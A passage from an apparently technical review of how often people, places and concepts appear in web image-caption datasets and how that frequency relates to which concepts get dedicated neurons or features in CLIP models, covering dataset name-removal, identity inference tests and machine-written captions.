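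Researchers searched LAION-2B's captions for keywords that signal four kinds of information: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what comes before or after. Keywords such as "right of" also appear in phrases like "right of way", so the researchers read 100 matching examples of each kind and reduced their estimates to account for false matches. They then asked groups of people to write captions for 100 photographs. One group got the instructions used for COCO, an older collection of captioned photographs, and another was told to include all four kinds of information.

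| Kind of information | LAION-2B, keyword found | LAION-2B, estimate after reading | COCO's instructions | Asked for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3% | 0.1% | 8% | 14% |
| Number | 8.8% | 1.7% | 23% | 39% |
| Absence | 0.8% | 0.1% | 2% | 52% |
| Before or after | 0.9% | 0.2% | 2% | 44% |

The last column shows that people can supply this information when asked, so difficulty putting it into words doesn't fully explain the gaps in web captions. The contrast with the COCO group exists partly because COCO's caption writers were told not to describe what might have happened in the past or future.

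A plain keyword search can be unreliable. In the reading step, only about a fifth of the captions with number keywords gave the number of something visible in the picture.

Because of reporting bias, many captions can mention a concept even though most images that show it have captions that leave it out. An estimated 0.1% of LAION-2B captions describe a position. That is about two million captions, far more than most famous people are likely to have. But nearly every picture with two objects shows one to the left of, above or behind the other, so captions mention position in a tiny share of the pictures where they could. CLIP models trained on LAION scored between 26% and 31% on a test of position, where guessing would give 25%. Captions mention counts more often, and the models scored between 43% and 64% on a test of counting, where guessing would give 11%.

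This fits the idea that a high mention rate matters more than a high count. But it isn't a clean test, because "left of" looks different in every picture, while a politician looks much the same across pictures.

### OpenAI's 400 million pairs

All these counts come from public collections. OpenAI has not released its own pairs, and outsiders know about them mostly from a few sentences and a footnote by Radford and colleagues. The company had considered YFCC100M, a set of 100 million Flickr photographs, but many of the titles were file names such as "20160716_113957.JPG". Keeping only photographs with English titles or descriptions in ordinary language left about 15 million.

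OpenAI then searched publicly available internet sources, which it did not name, for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. Besides the Wikipedia words and article names, the queries included pairs of words that often occur together and entries from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. The limit of 20,000 pairs per query kept common words from dominating the dataset. The 400 million pairs average only 800 per query, so most queries must have fallen far short of the limit.

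*Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes how the MetaCLIP project at Meta tried to rebuild this procedure. The team assembled their own list of 500,000 entries from the same four kinds of source, but had to guess some of the cut-offs. They couldn't find search volumes for Wikipedia articles, so they used page views on 26 random days between 2018 and 2022. They replaced the unknown web sources with copies of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from January 2021 to January 2023.

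Searching English captions for these entries produced 1.6 billion image-caption pairs, with an average of 3.5 entries per caption. The distribution again had a very long tail. About 114,000 entries had no matches, and the 16,000 with more than 20,000 matches each accounted for about 95% of the total.

The next step cut the pool to 400 million pairs. If $n_e$ captions in the pool contain entry $e$, that entry selects each of them with probability $20{,}000/n_e$, or with certainty if $n_e$ is below 20,000. A pair survives if any of its entries selects it, so its chance is

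$$P(\text{keep}) = 1-\prod_{e}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{20{,}000}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

where the product runs over the entries in its caption. The word "photo" has 54 million matches, so on its own it would save a caption about once in 2,700 tries. A caption that also contains a rare bird's name is certain to stay.

An entry can appear in more captions than the limit of 20,000, because a caption is kept if it is sampled for any entry it contains. Suppose 200,000 captions name a politician, and half of them also contain a much rarer entry, such as the name of a small town. Those 100,000 are all kept. About a tenth of the rest are kept for the politician's name, which brings the total to 110,000, more than five times the limit. Xu and colleagues say that only 20,000 captions with the word "photo" remain, but under their own rule the number should be much higher. If OpenAI's procedure works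 in the same way, well-known people could also far exceed the limit in CLIP's training set.

MetaCLIP also includes a comparison that the 2024 study lacked, in which researchers changed the concept frequencies themselves. Xu and colleagues trained one model on the balanced 400 million pairs and another on the whole pool of 1.6 billion, for the same number of steps. The pool contains every pair in the balanced set, so no concept had fewer examples in it. Yet accuracy on a test of bird species was 63.4% with the balanced set and only 50.8% with the pool. Because the pool has four times as many pairs, training on it used each bird picture about 8 times instead of 32. A concept's share of the training examples therefore matters as well as its count, which is a reason to be careful when comparing counts between datasets of different sizes.

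In another run, they enlarged the balanced set to a billion pairs by adding examples of the less common entries, and accuracy on birds rose to 71.4%. Accuracy on car models, however, was higher with the unbalanced pool, at 77.0% compared with 70.7%, perhaps because balancing reduces the number of car examples.

### Public counts as a substitute

Qu and Xie provide the best direct evidence that public counts can stand in for OpenAI's. They tested two versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using a CLIP image encoder. One used an encoder trained on LAION-400M, and the other used OpenAI's encoder. Word-pair statistics from LAION-400M predicted the accuracy of both versions. On two sets of questions, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.62 for the LAION version and 0.76 and 0.73 for the OpenAI version.

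This is encouraging but not conclusive. Questions about unusual combinations may be harder for any model, whatever its training data, and that alone could produce similar correlations. The same objection applies to the "Let It Wag!" results. On concepts that are rare in public data, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 dropped by 30 points and the LAION-400M version by 27, but many of those concepts are bird species and aircraft models that are easily confused.

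Other results show that the collections differ in content. Xu and colleagues compared ViT-B/32 models trained on three sets of about 400 million pairs. On a test of recognizing car models, the network trained on OpenAI's data scored 59.7%, the one trained on MetaCLIP's scored 70.7% and the one trained on LAION's scored 79.2%. On handwritten digits, the network trained on OpenAI's data scored highest. Their averages over 26 tests were within two points of one another, so similar averages don't show that two training sets have the same content.

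LAION-400M is also a biased stand-in because its makers used CLIP to decide which image-caption pairs to keep. If CLIP doesn't recognise a person, pictures captioned with that person's name are more likely to score below the cut-off and be removed. This filtering would lower the person's count in LAION-400M, so comparing these counts with CLIP's neurons would make the link between frequency and recognition look stronger than it is.

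MetaCLIP avoids that problem because it selects pairs by their text alone, and the project has published how many pairs match each entry. But OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, and MetaCLIP's web pages date from 2021 to 2023, so the count for someone who became famous later in 2021 would be misleadingly high. Xu and colleagues also blurred faces in the images before training, so MetaCLIP's own models are a poor choice for studying neurons that respond to a person's face, though the caption counts are still useful. The successor, *Meta CLIP 2*, resembles OpenAI's set less because it covers web pages in many languages, while OpenAI took its queries from English Wikipedia.

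For ordinary objects, public counts are probably good enough to separate the common from the rare. For a particular person, a difference between 100 and 100,000 captions is likely to hold in OpenAI's data too, but one between 2,000 and 4,000 may not. Checking a name in more than one public collection helps, especially if only one of them was filtered with CLIP. It may also be possible to estimate counts from the model itself. Merullo (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated term frequencies in a language model's training text from how the model represents facts, and the method worked on a second model with different training data. A researcher who needs exact counts can instead study a CLIP model whose training pairs are public.

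## Whether frequent people and places get their own neurons

Goh and colleagues suggested that it is partly random which people get their own neurons in CLIP, but that having one seems to correlate with how common a person is in the training data and how strongly people react to that person. They published no counts of names or measure of reactions, so the claim rests on comparing the neurons they found with what they knew about who was famous.

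### One person in every model

Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, when he was president of the United States. They also found neurons for Jesus Christ, Hitler and Lady Gaga. Goh and colleagues note that pictures of politicians and celebrities speaking are among the most popular online and are hard to caption without knowing who is in them. Strong feelings about a public figure may also influence the caption, whatever else the picture shows.

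Trump was both very common online and very divisive, so researchers can't tell from his neuron which of the two mattered. To find out, they would need to study people who appear in many captions but provoke little feeling, such as successful golfers, and people who appear in few captions but provoke strong feeling.

Luck could also explain part of the result, because the examples came from four networks. Someone with a neuron in all four might still have only a 47% chance of getting one in the next network, since a person with that chance in each network would have a neuron in all four about 5% of the time. If 50 people were equally prominent and each had a 35% chance of a neuron in any one network, there would be a 53% chance that at least one of them had a neuron in all four. The main reason to doubt that the result was luck is that the person with a neuron in all four was Trump, whom many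 people would have picked in advance as the most discussed person of 2019.

Goh and colleagues also guessed that a model trained on data from 2016 would have had a Hillary Clinton neuron. In the models they examined, some neurons respond weakly to her but more strongly to other things. They did not test the guess, which would require training the same kind of network on pairs collected in 2016. The guess also depends on Clinton being much rarer in the 2019 data, which outsiders can't check without OpenAI's pairs, though many photographs from the 2016 campaign were presumably still online three years later.

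### Australia and the United Kingdom

A region neuron responds to the names of a region's countries and cities, and often to its architecture, clothing, wildlife, public figures and most common ethnicity. Many also respond to their region on an unlabeled world map. By the strict count, which uses only top words, RN50x4 has 64 region neurons (2.5% of the layer), and the share in the other models is between 2% and 4%. The wider estimate of about 4% would be roughly 100 neurons in RN50x4.

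Region neurons provide the best evidence against a simple frequency rule. Every model had an Australia neuron, but some seemed to have none for the United Kingdom. Goh and colleagues concluded that frequency doesn't fully explain which region neurons form.

They gave no counts for the two countries, but public data support the comparison. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the country in English captions from three web collections. Each caption mentioned one of 20 everyday things, such as a house, a road or a flag. Of the captions that gave a location, 48.0% were about the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. North America as a whole averaged 37.8% across the three collections. The United States and Canada can't account for more than that, so the United Kingdom's share must be at least 10%. Oceania, which includes Australia,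 averaged 5.2%. The United Kingdom is therefore at least about twice as common as Australia in these captions. The same is probably true of OpenAI's data, which is also in English.

However, Basu and colleagues counted captions about London, Scotland or Wales as captions about the United Kingdom. CLIP might respond to those captions with several narrower neurons, and then the UK total would be the wrong number to compare with Australia's.

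Goh and colleagues offered a different explanation. When a model has no United Kingdom neuron, its Europe neuron seems to cover the country. Some models have several neurons for parts of Africa, while others have one for the whole continent. Australia is both a country and a continent, so it is harder to divide or merge with its neighbours. This explanation fits the examples, but the researchers thought of it after seeing them. A fairer test would be to predict that, among equally common places, the neurons for those in an obvious larger group vary more from model to model.

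Frequency may still influence how finely a model divides the world into regions. CLIP has neurons for parts of the United States, such as the West Coast. Its general United States neuron usually doesn't respond to the names of American cities, while its Europe neuron does respond to the names of European cities. The United States is also one of the two most common countries in all three collections that Basu and colleagues studied.

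Africa provides a rough check on whether neurons follow caption frequency. RN50x4 has three Africa neurons, which Goh and colleagues put at about 4% of its region neurons. African countries account for 3.8% of the captions with a location in the public collections, while Africa has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. The close match between 4% and 3.8% is partly luck, because three neurons would be 4.7% of 64 region neurons but only 3% of 100, and one more neuron would raise either figure by about a third. Still, Africa's share of the neurons is clearly closer to its share of the captions than to its share of land or people.

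### Why most people share neurons

Superposition offers a reason why frequency might matter. In the toy network that Elhage and colleagues studied, each feature $i$ has a frequency $p_i$ and an importance $I_i$. When the feature is present, its value $x_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is 0. The network compresses the features into a few dimensions and tries to recover them as $x_i'$, with the loss

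$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

Suppose there are two features but only one neuron. If the network gives the neuron to feature 1 and ignores feature 2, the average loss is about $I_2p_2/3$, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. The network could instead let the features share the neuron, with positive activations for feature 1 and negative ones for feature 2. It then makes errors only when both are present, and the average loss is

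$$\frac{p_1p_2(I_1+I_2)}{6}$$

Ignoring a feature therefore adds more error if the feature is common or important. Sharing a neuron between two rare features adds very little error, because they seldom appear together. If each is in 1 of 1,000 images and they are equally important, sharing adds a thousandth as much error as ignoring one of them.

When feature 2 is rare, it is worth giving feature 1 the whole neuron only if

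$$p_1 > \frac{2I_2}{I_1+I_2}$$

A feature that appears in half of all images meets this condition if it is more than three times as important as the other feature. A feature that appears in 1 of 1,000 images would have to be about 2,000 times as important.

Any one person appears in a tiny share of web images, which would explain why CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons.

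The same calculation makes the Trump neuron harder to explain, since he too can have appeared in only a small share of the images. Part of the answer may be that the neuron also responds to his associates and slogans, so its subject is more common than he is. Strong reactions to a person could also make that person more important in the toy network's sense. If captions nearly always name Trump when he is in the picture, recognising him lowers CLIP's loss more often than recognising someone captions usually don't mention.

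The toy network's features also occur independently, while politicians often appear together. And a dimension in the toy network need not be a neuron, because several neurons could store one feature together. In CLIP's ResNets, the ReLU function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave five features different frequencies and had a network store them in two dimensions. Jain ran each arrangement eight times, changing only the random seed. When the most important features were also the most common, they got dimensions to themselves. When the most important features were the rarest, every stored feature had to share a dimension. Jain concluded that importance matters more than frequency.

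When all five features were equally important, the network left out the most common ones, the opposite of what a frequency rule would predict. This is probably because a network can approximate a feature that is almost always present by its average, without storing it. Sharing a dimension with such a feature would also cause frequent errors. No person appears in anywhere near that large a share of web images, so this result is only weak evidence against the claim about CLIP. A few outcomes also depended on the seed, which fits the idea that chance plays a part.

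There is some direct evidence that concepts share neurons in CLIP. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) showed 500 drawings of coloured shapes to a CLIP Vision Transformer and found a neuron that responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of properties that shared more neurons also tended to be closer together in the final embedding and easier to confuse, though the correlation was weak. Because the study used only simple shapes, it can't show whether concepts of specific people share neurons too.

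The contrastive loss may also make frequency matter less than it does in other networks. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of CLIP models on each ImageNet class with the number of training pairs for that class. The correlation was weaker than for ordinary classifiers, and weaker still with larger training sets. An ordinary classifier compares every image with every class, so common classes always compete with rare ones, whereas CLIP compares an image only with the captions in its batch. A batch of 1,024 captioned ImageNet pictures covers only about 600 of the 1,000 classes.

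Wen and colleagues then trained ordinary classifiers that considered only a random selection of classes at each step, and these became less biased towards common classes. The results concern accuracy rather than neurons, but they suggest that how well CLIP learns a concept depends on more than the concept's share of the data.

### Which concepts get their own features

Researchers have tested the effect of frequency more thoroughly with sparse autoencoders than with neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features. The model then described what each feature responds to, and a person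 judged whether any description singled out the concept.

Templeton and colleagues compared which concepts had a feature with word counts for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. Common concepts usually had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of features that were not dead. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million such features, so its threshold was a little under 1 in 12 million tokens. They estimate that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion features that are not dead.

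The link with frequency is strong, but it may reflect the autoencoders more than the model. All three autoencoders used the same model, and the threshold fell as the number of working features rose, so it can't be a fixed property of the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. The model can also represent a place by combining broader features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". The autoencoders' training text was also very similar to the model's own, so the researchers couldn't tell whether frequency in the autoencoders' text or in the model's mattered.

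An autoencoder and a CLIP layer must both represent many concepts with a limited number of units. If CLIP's neurons followed the same rule as Claude's autoencoder, a layer of 2,560 neurons would have an even chance of containing one for a concept that appears in about 1 of 2,560 images. That is about 156,000 of CLIP's 400 million pairs, or nearly eight times OpenAI's limit for a single query, so probably few people would appear often enough. This is only an illustration, because the rule for Claude counts tokens rather than images, and CLIP's neurons develop through matching images with captions rather than copying activations.

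Larger autoencoders also divided places more finely. The smallest had one San Francisco feature, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. If neurons behave similarly, a small CLIP model might have only a Europe neuron, while a larger one might also have a United Kingdom neuron. Goh and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, so size rather than chance could explain why some lacked a United Kingdom neuron.

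Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, studied how much chance affects an autoencoder's features. They trained autoencoders on the embeddings of CLIP and three related models. For one of those models, SigLIP 2, they trained five autoencoders with 4,096 features each that differed only in their random seed. They matched features between runs as closely as possible and measured the similarity of their directions, where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.16 for all features but 0.92 for the 512 with the highest average activation, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation.

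Many of the rarely used features had a clear subject, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, but the autoencoders did not find them consistently. This resembles the pattern among CLIP's person neurons, where only Trump's appeared in every model. But average activation depends on how strongly a feature responds as well as how often, so it doesn't measure frequency alone. The experiment also used the same vision-language model throughout, so it doesn't show how much a model's own neurons would change with retraining.

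Saying that a concept has "its own" feature can also be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples. It reports that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. A study that looked only at the strongest activations could therefore overcount the concepts that have their own feature or neuron.

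### A test with repeated training

Researchers could test the claim about people and places by training the same CLIP network many times on a public dataset, changing only the random seed. Because every network would be the same size, any differences between them would come from chance rather than size.

Before training, researchers would fix a list of perhaps 1,000 people and places, with caption counts spread evenly between 10 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. The list should include people who are equally common but provoke different reactions, which they could measure by the share of captions with emotional words. It should also include equally common places, some that belong to an obvious larger group and some that don't. Fixing the list in advance prevents researchers from noticing a Trump neuron first and explaining it afterwards.

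The researchers would also need a strict definition of having a neuron. For a person, they could require a neuron to respond more to that person's photographs and printed name than to those of similar people in similar settings. One of the 2,560 neurons may seem to fit by luck, so they should choose the best neuron using half of the photographs and test it on the other half. They should also check moderate activations to see whether the neuron is usually active for something else.

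*Sparse CLIP* (2026) suggests a quick way to do part of this search. For a version of CLIP with sparse features, it ranks 98,619 words by how strongly they activate each feature, then compares the top words with the top images. For most features, the words matched the images. Researchers could add every name on the list to the vocabulary and find the features for which each name ranks first. This would complement the neuron test, because a person without their own neuron might still have a sparse feature.

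If $q$ is the chance that a training run produces a neuron for a given name, the researchers could then fit

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\log_{10}f+c\,r+d\,g$$

where $f$ is the number of captions with the name, $r$ measures how strongly people react, and $g$ is 1 for a place that belongs to an obvious larger group and 0 otherwise. The 2021 claim predicts that $b$ and $c$ are both positive, and the explanation for the missing United Kingdom neurons predicts that $d$ is negative. If $b$ were close to zero, frequency would not help to predict who gets a neuron once the other two factors were known.

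Repeated runs would also measure the role of chance directly. If a name got a neuron in all of 20 runs, the researchers could be 95% confident that its chance of getting one in a new run was at least 86%, compared with 47% if it got one in all of four runs. If a name got a neuron in about half of the runs, that would show that models trained on the same captions can differ in which people they have neurons for. To test the guess about Clinton, the researchers could train one group of models on pairs collected in 2016 and another on pairs from 2019.

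## Names in captions

Testing which people get their own neurons requires captions that name people. Some of the best-known public datasets have almost no such captions because their makers removed the names.

### What dataset makers do with names

*Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018) introduced CC3M, a set of about 3.3 million web images with cleaned-up alt text, mainly for training programs that write captions. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* explains that names were removed because pictures often don't contain enough information to work them out, and because a model would find it very hard to learn precise identification and sentence writing at the same time. The cleaning program therefore turns "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" into "actor on the red carpet". It also deletes the city from "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" and shortens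 "Italian cuisine" to "cuisine".

*Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced CC12M, a later set of 12.4 million pairs that keeps the alt text much closer to its original form. To protect privacy, however, an automatic detector replaced people's names with a placeholder, which changed about 25% of the captions. Names of places and brands stayed. "Zanzibar" never appears in CC3M but appears 1,138 times in CC12M, and "Chevrolet" goes from 1 appearance to 12,181. CC12M is only about four times as large, so its size explains little of the increase. The detector also missed the names of some fictional characters, including Luffy, a comic-book pirate, whose name appears 152 times.

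Replacing a name with a placeholder doesn't always hide who is in the picture. One CC12M caption describes the unnamed person as the first US president to attend a sumo tournament at a particular arena, and only one person can match that description.

Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015) released *YFCC100M*, a set of 99.2 million Flickr photographs with the titles, descriptions and tags that users wrote. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015), titles average about three words, and only 32% of the images have a description. Popular tags include "baby", "family", "beach" and "city", so the names are probably more often those of relatives and holiday destinations than of celebrities. A first name such as "Anna" refers to a different person in each family's album, so it doesn't reliably identify one face.

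LAION-400M uses the alt text of web images, unchanged, as captions. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues searched these captions for the names of 507 actors and found all of them.

| Dataset | In place of a person's name | Places and brands |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | A general word such as "actor" | Almost all gone |
| CC12M | One placeholder for everybody | Kept |
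| YFCC100M | The name, if the user wrote it | Kept |
| LAION-400M | The name, if the alt text has it | Kept |

Even in raw text, how often a caption names someone depends on where the picture comes from. *Transform and Tell* (2020) found that 97% of *New York Times* photo captions contain at least one name of some kind, and 68% contain a person's name. Someone photographed mostly by the press will therefore be named in a high share of the captions for their pictures, even if there are few pictures of them.

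At the other extreme, *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) builds a training set by searching the web for the names of things listed in Wikidata. In training, half the text comes from the alt text and half from the search term and its synonyms, so a picture of a zipper may have the caption "clasp locker". This could help with the "Grus grus" problem, because a model would see a bird's common and scientific names with the same pictures.

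### What a model can learn without names

If two actors both appear with the caption "actor on the red carpet", CLIP's text encoder never receives their names, and the captions don't help CLIP tell them apart. The same is true of the two politicians captioned "a politician speaks". A model trained on CC3M should still learn what actors and red carpets look like, and one trained on CC12M could also learn to recognise Chevrolets and pictures of Zanzibar.

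Removing names from captions makes a model less likely to develop a neuron for a particular person, but doesn't rule it out. Captions may still mention the person's office, films or sports team, and the name may be printed in the picture. In a model trained on CC12M, the image encoder might learn to recognise a president from captions about presidential visits, even if the text encoder learns nothing about the president's name.

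These are predictions based on how CLIP is trained. No published study seems to have compared person neurons in models trained on CC3M, CC12M, YFCC and LAION. The four models in which Goh and colleagues found a Trump neuron were all trained on OpenAI's data. Crabbé and colleagues compared CLIP models trained on different datasets, but their probe images had no labels for particular people.

### Choosing one name from a thousand

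Researchers have tested more directly whether CLIP connects names with faces. Hintersdorf and colleagues developed an "identity inference attack" to find out whether a model's training set included a particular person. It requires only the person's name, some photographs of them and the model's scores.

The tester puts the real name on a list of 1,000 names and inserts each one into 21 prompts, such as "a photo of X" and "X at a gala". For each prompt, CLIP picks the best-matching name for every photograph, and the name it picks most often becomes that prompt's answer, $z_i^*$. The score is the number of prompts that give the real name:

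$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{21}\mathbb{1}\left[z_i^*=z_{\text{real}}\right]$$

If $S$ is at least 1, the tester concludes that the training set contained the person.

Hintersdorf and colleagues first tried this on three Vision Transformers trained on LAION-400M. Most of the 507 actors appeared in too many captions to make a demanding test, so the researchers used only people whose names appeared in fewer than 300. They added 18 European celebrities they expected to be missing from the dataset, but 10 were in it. This left 144 people who were in the training set and only 8 who were not.

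They then ran a more controlled test with CC3M, whose captions contain no people's names. They used face recognition to pick 200 actors who rarely or never appeared in its images, and added captioned pictures of 100 of them. They trained 18 models, one for each combination of three image encoders and six numbers of added pictures per person, from 1 to 75.

With 30 photographs of each person, the test correctly identified the following shares of the people who were in the training data:

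| Model | Training pairs per person | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| All three LAION-400M models | Fewer than 300 | At least 69% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 25–50 | About 60% |
| All three encoders, CC3M | 75 | More than 95% |
| ViT-B/32, CC3M | 10 | About 67% |
| ViT-B/32, CC3M | 1 | 24.9% |

A single captioned picture was therefore sometimes enough for a model to learn a name, although the CC3M models processed that picture 50 times, once in each pass through their training data. The ViT-B/32 versions of these models recognised only about 14% of ImageNet photographs, so a model can learn names without being good at recognising objects.

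The number of photographs used in the test mattered less. Using more than about 20 brought little improvement for the CC3M models, and fewer were generally enough for the LAION models. Extra photographs helped least for people who were common in the training data. In the ViT-B/32 models, they made little difference for people with more than about 125 training pictures in LAION-400M or about 10 in CC3M.

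The test wrongly identified fewer than 1.8% of the people missing from the CC3M training data, and none of those missing from LAION-400M. But only 8 people were missing from LAION-400M, so zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to 31%. The researchers' argument that errors are very unlikely wrongly assumes that the model would have to guess the right name independently for many photographs. A model that wrongly connects a face with a name will probably do so in most photographs of that face. If each of the 21 prompts produced one random name per person, about 2% of people would be wrongly identified, close to the highest rate observed.

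The list of names is a bigger concern. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe it as random combinations of common American first names and surnames. In the CC3M models, the names of the 100 added actors were practically the only people's names in the training captions. An actor's name might therefore have scored higher than 999 unfamiliar ones because the model had learned that it goes with pictures of actors, even if it couldn't tell the actors apart. The 100 actors left out of training don't control for this, because their names were unfamiliar too. A better list would include the names of the other 99 added actors.

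An earlier test of OpenAI's CLIP avoided this problem, because all the names on its lists belonged to celebrities. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP chose the right name for 59.2% of photographs when it had 100 names to choose from, and for 43.3% when it had 1,000. Random guessing would be right 1% and 0.1% of the time.

### Recognising a person without a person neuron

These tests compare the embedding of a whole image with the embedding of a name. The image embedding depends on many neurons, so none of the tests shows that a model has a neuron for any particular person.

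Suppose a model has three neurons, for tennis, Spain and film. Photographs of Ana activate the first two, photographs of Ben activate tennis and film, and photographs of Carla activate Spain and film. The activations are then (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If the text encoder gives each name the matching direction, a photograph of Ana has a cosine similarity of 1 with "Ana" and

$$\frac{1\cdot1+1\cdot0+0\cdot1}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2}=0.5$$

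with "Ben", and the same with "Carla". The model names all three people correctly, yet every neuron responds to two of them. With 100 neurons of this kind, there are 161,700 possible combinations of three, so a model could distinguish a great many people without a neuron for any of them.

A model can also fail the name test and still have a neuron for the person. If the training captions always replaced the person's name with a placeholder, the text encoder couldn't connect the name with the face, but the image encoder might still have developed a neuron for them because of their films or job. Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt that masking names would fully protect people's privacy, because a tester could ask about someone's films, occupation or home town instead.

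### Neurons joined by spelling

A neuron's response to a printed name can also mislead, because some neurons respond to unrelated things with similar names. Goh and colleagues found one neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, one for "actor" and "velociraptor", and one for Christmas and the word "ass". They also describe an angel neuron that responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map.

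The researchers call the subjects of such neurons "conjoined". The subjects overlap in one superficial way, such as spelling, but the neuron also responds to other things connected with each of them. These neurons fall between two more familiar kinds. One kind detects a simple feature that two subjects share, such as a string of letters. The other detects two subjects that have nothing in common.

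Goh and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why one neuron responds to two subjects. Early in training, the model may have been unable to tell the printed words apart, and the neuron may have kept responding to both subjects after the model learned to distinguish the words. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some pictures, for example when the letters are very large. Or sharing a neuron may be an efficient way to store several concepts, as in superposition.

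They also warn that the links may be coincidences. Any two subjects can resemble each other in many ways, so someone who looks through thousands of neurons will probably find some suspicious pairs. To test this, researchers could list the subjects of many polysemantic neurons and measure how similar the spellings are within each neuron. They could then shuffle the subjects between neurons and measure again. If the spellings in the real groups were no more alike than in the shuffled ones, coincidence would be enough to explain the links.

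The text encoder might also contribute. Radford and colleagues' version converts captions to lower case and splits them into common chunks of letters, so two rare names with the same beginning may share a chunk. That could make their embeddings more similar at first and push the image encoder towards treating them alike. But a well-known name such as Philadelphia may have its own chunk, so this may not explain the best-known example.

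Someone who finds a neuron that responds to "Philip" needs to test it with photographs of a particular Philip and with pictures of Philadelphia before calling it a person neuron.

### Names in machine-written captions

Since about 2023, many developers have replaced some or all of their web captions with captions written by another model, which are usually more fluent and describe more of what is visible. *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) found that machine-written captions mentioned the kinds of object in its test sets about 20 times as often as the original captions did. Replacing web captions therefore increases the share of pictures whose captions mention ordinary objects.

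Machine-written captions can omit names that the original captions included. *CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph whose original caption described a male northern cardinal feeding a fledgling. The machine-written caption was "Two birds sitting on a tree branch." In a sample of 10 million images, the machine-written captions contained less than a fifth as many different three-word sequences as the originals.

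Yu and colleagues trained models that describe pictures on the same images with different captions. In the examples they show, the models trained on the original captions could name celebrities, artworks and places, while the model trained on machine-written captions gave only general descriptions. They attribute this to the captioning model, which had learned from datasets such as CC3M. The removal of names from CC3M in 2018 therefore affected captions for hundreds of millions of other images. When they used a language model to merge the original and machine-written captions, a model trained on the merged captions could name people and places again.

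This evidence consists of examples rather than scores, and it doesn't show anything about concept neurons. All the models used the same image encoder, a frozen version of CLIP, so its neurons were identical in each. The models differed in the part that connects the encoder to the language model. The encoder may still have distinguished the celebrities, even when the full model could no longer name them.

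More recent captioning models don't necessarily lose names. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, trained a captioning model on examples that used names from the image's title if the picture supported them. They then trained vision-language models on 20 million pairs from each of several sources and scored how well the models identified things in 20 categories:

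| Training captions | Celebrities | Landmarks | Icons | Medical | Average of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alt text | 22.7 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 41.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, an existing model | 34.5 | 35.6 | 40.6 | 39.7 | 40.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 27.1 | 45.3 | 52.7 | 34.0 | 43.8 |
| Recap-DataComp-1B, an older set | 20.9 | 26.6 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 29.7 |

Both newer kinds of machine-written captions did better than alt text on celebrities. Zhang and colleagues' captions also did better on landmarks and icons, the category closest to brands, but worse on medical pictures. The older set did worse than alt text in all four categories shown, but it also used different images, so its captions may not be the only reason.

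The differences for single categories are uncertain, because the test had only about 60 pictures per category. The models also started with SigLIP, an image encoder already trained on web captions, so some of their knowledge of celebrities may have come from that earlier training. No study from 2026 seems to report separate scores for people, places and brands, or to examine how machine-written captions affect person neurons.

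Whether a caption names the person in an image depends largely on the text given to the captioning model. For its main set of a billion captions, *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) gave the model the page title and alt text, and instructed it to reuse any brand name in them. For a comparison set of 100 million, the paper gave the model only the image. A model given only the image can name only people it already recognises, so it is likely to describe a minor politician as "a man in a suit".

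Developers can also train on a mix of original and machine-written captions. Yu and colleagues note that this has worked well for CLIP, and that earlier studies found the original captions indispensable. Suppose 80% of the original captions for a politician's photographs include the politician's name, and none of the machine-written ones do. If training uses each kind half of the time, the name accompanies the photographs 40% of the time. By Schrodi and colleagues' argument, representing that politician would then help CLIP less in training than it would with only the original captions, but more than with only the machine-written ones.

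## Words printed in web images

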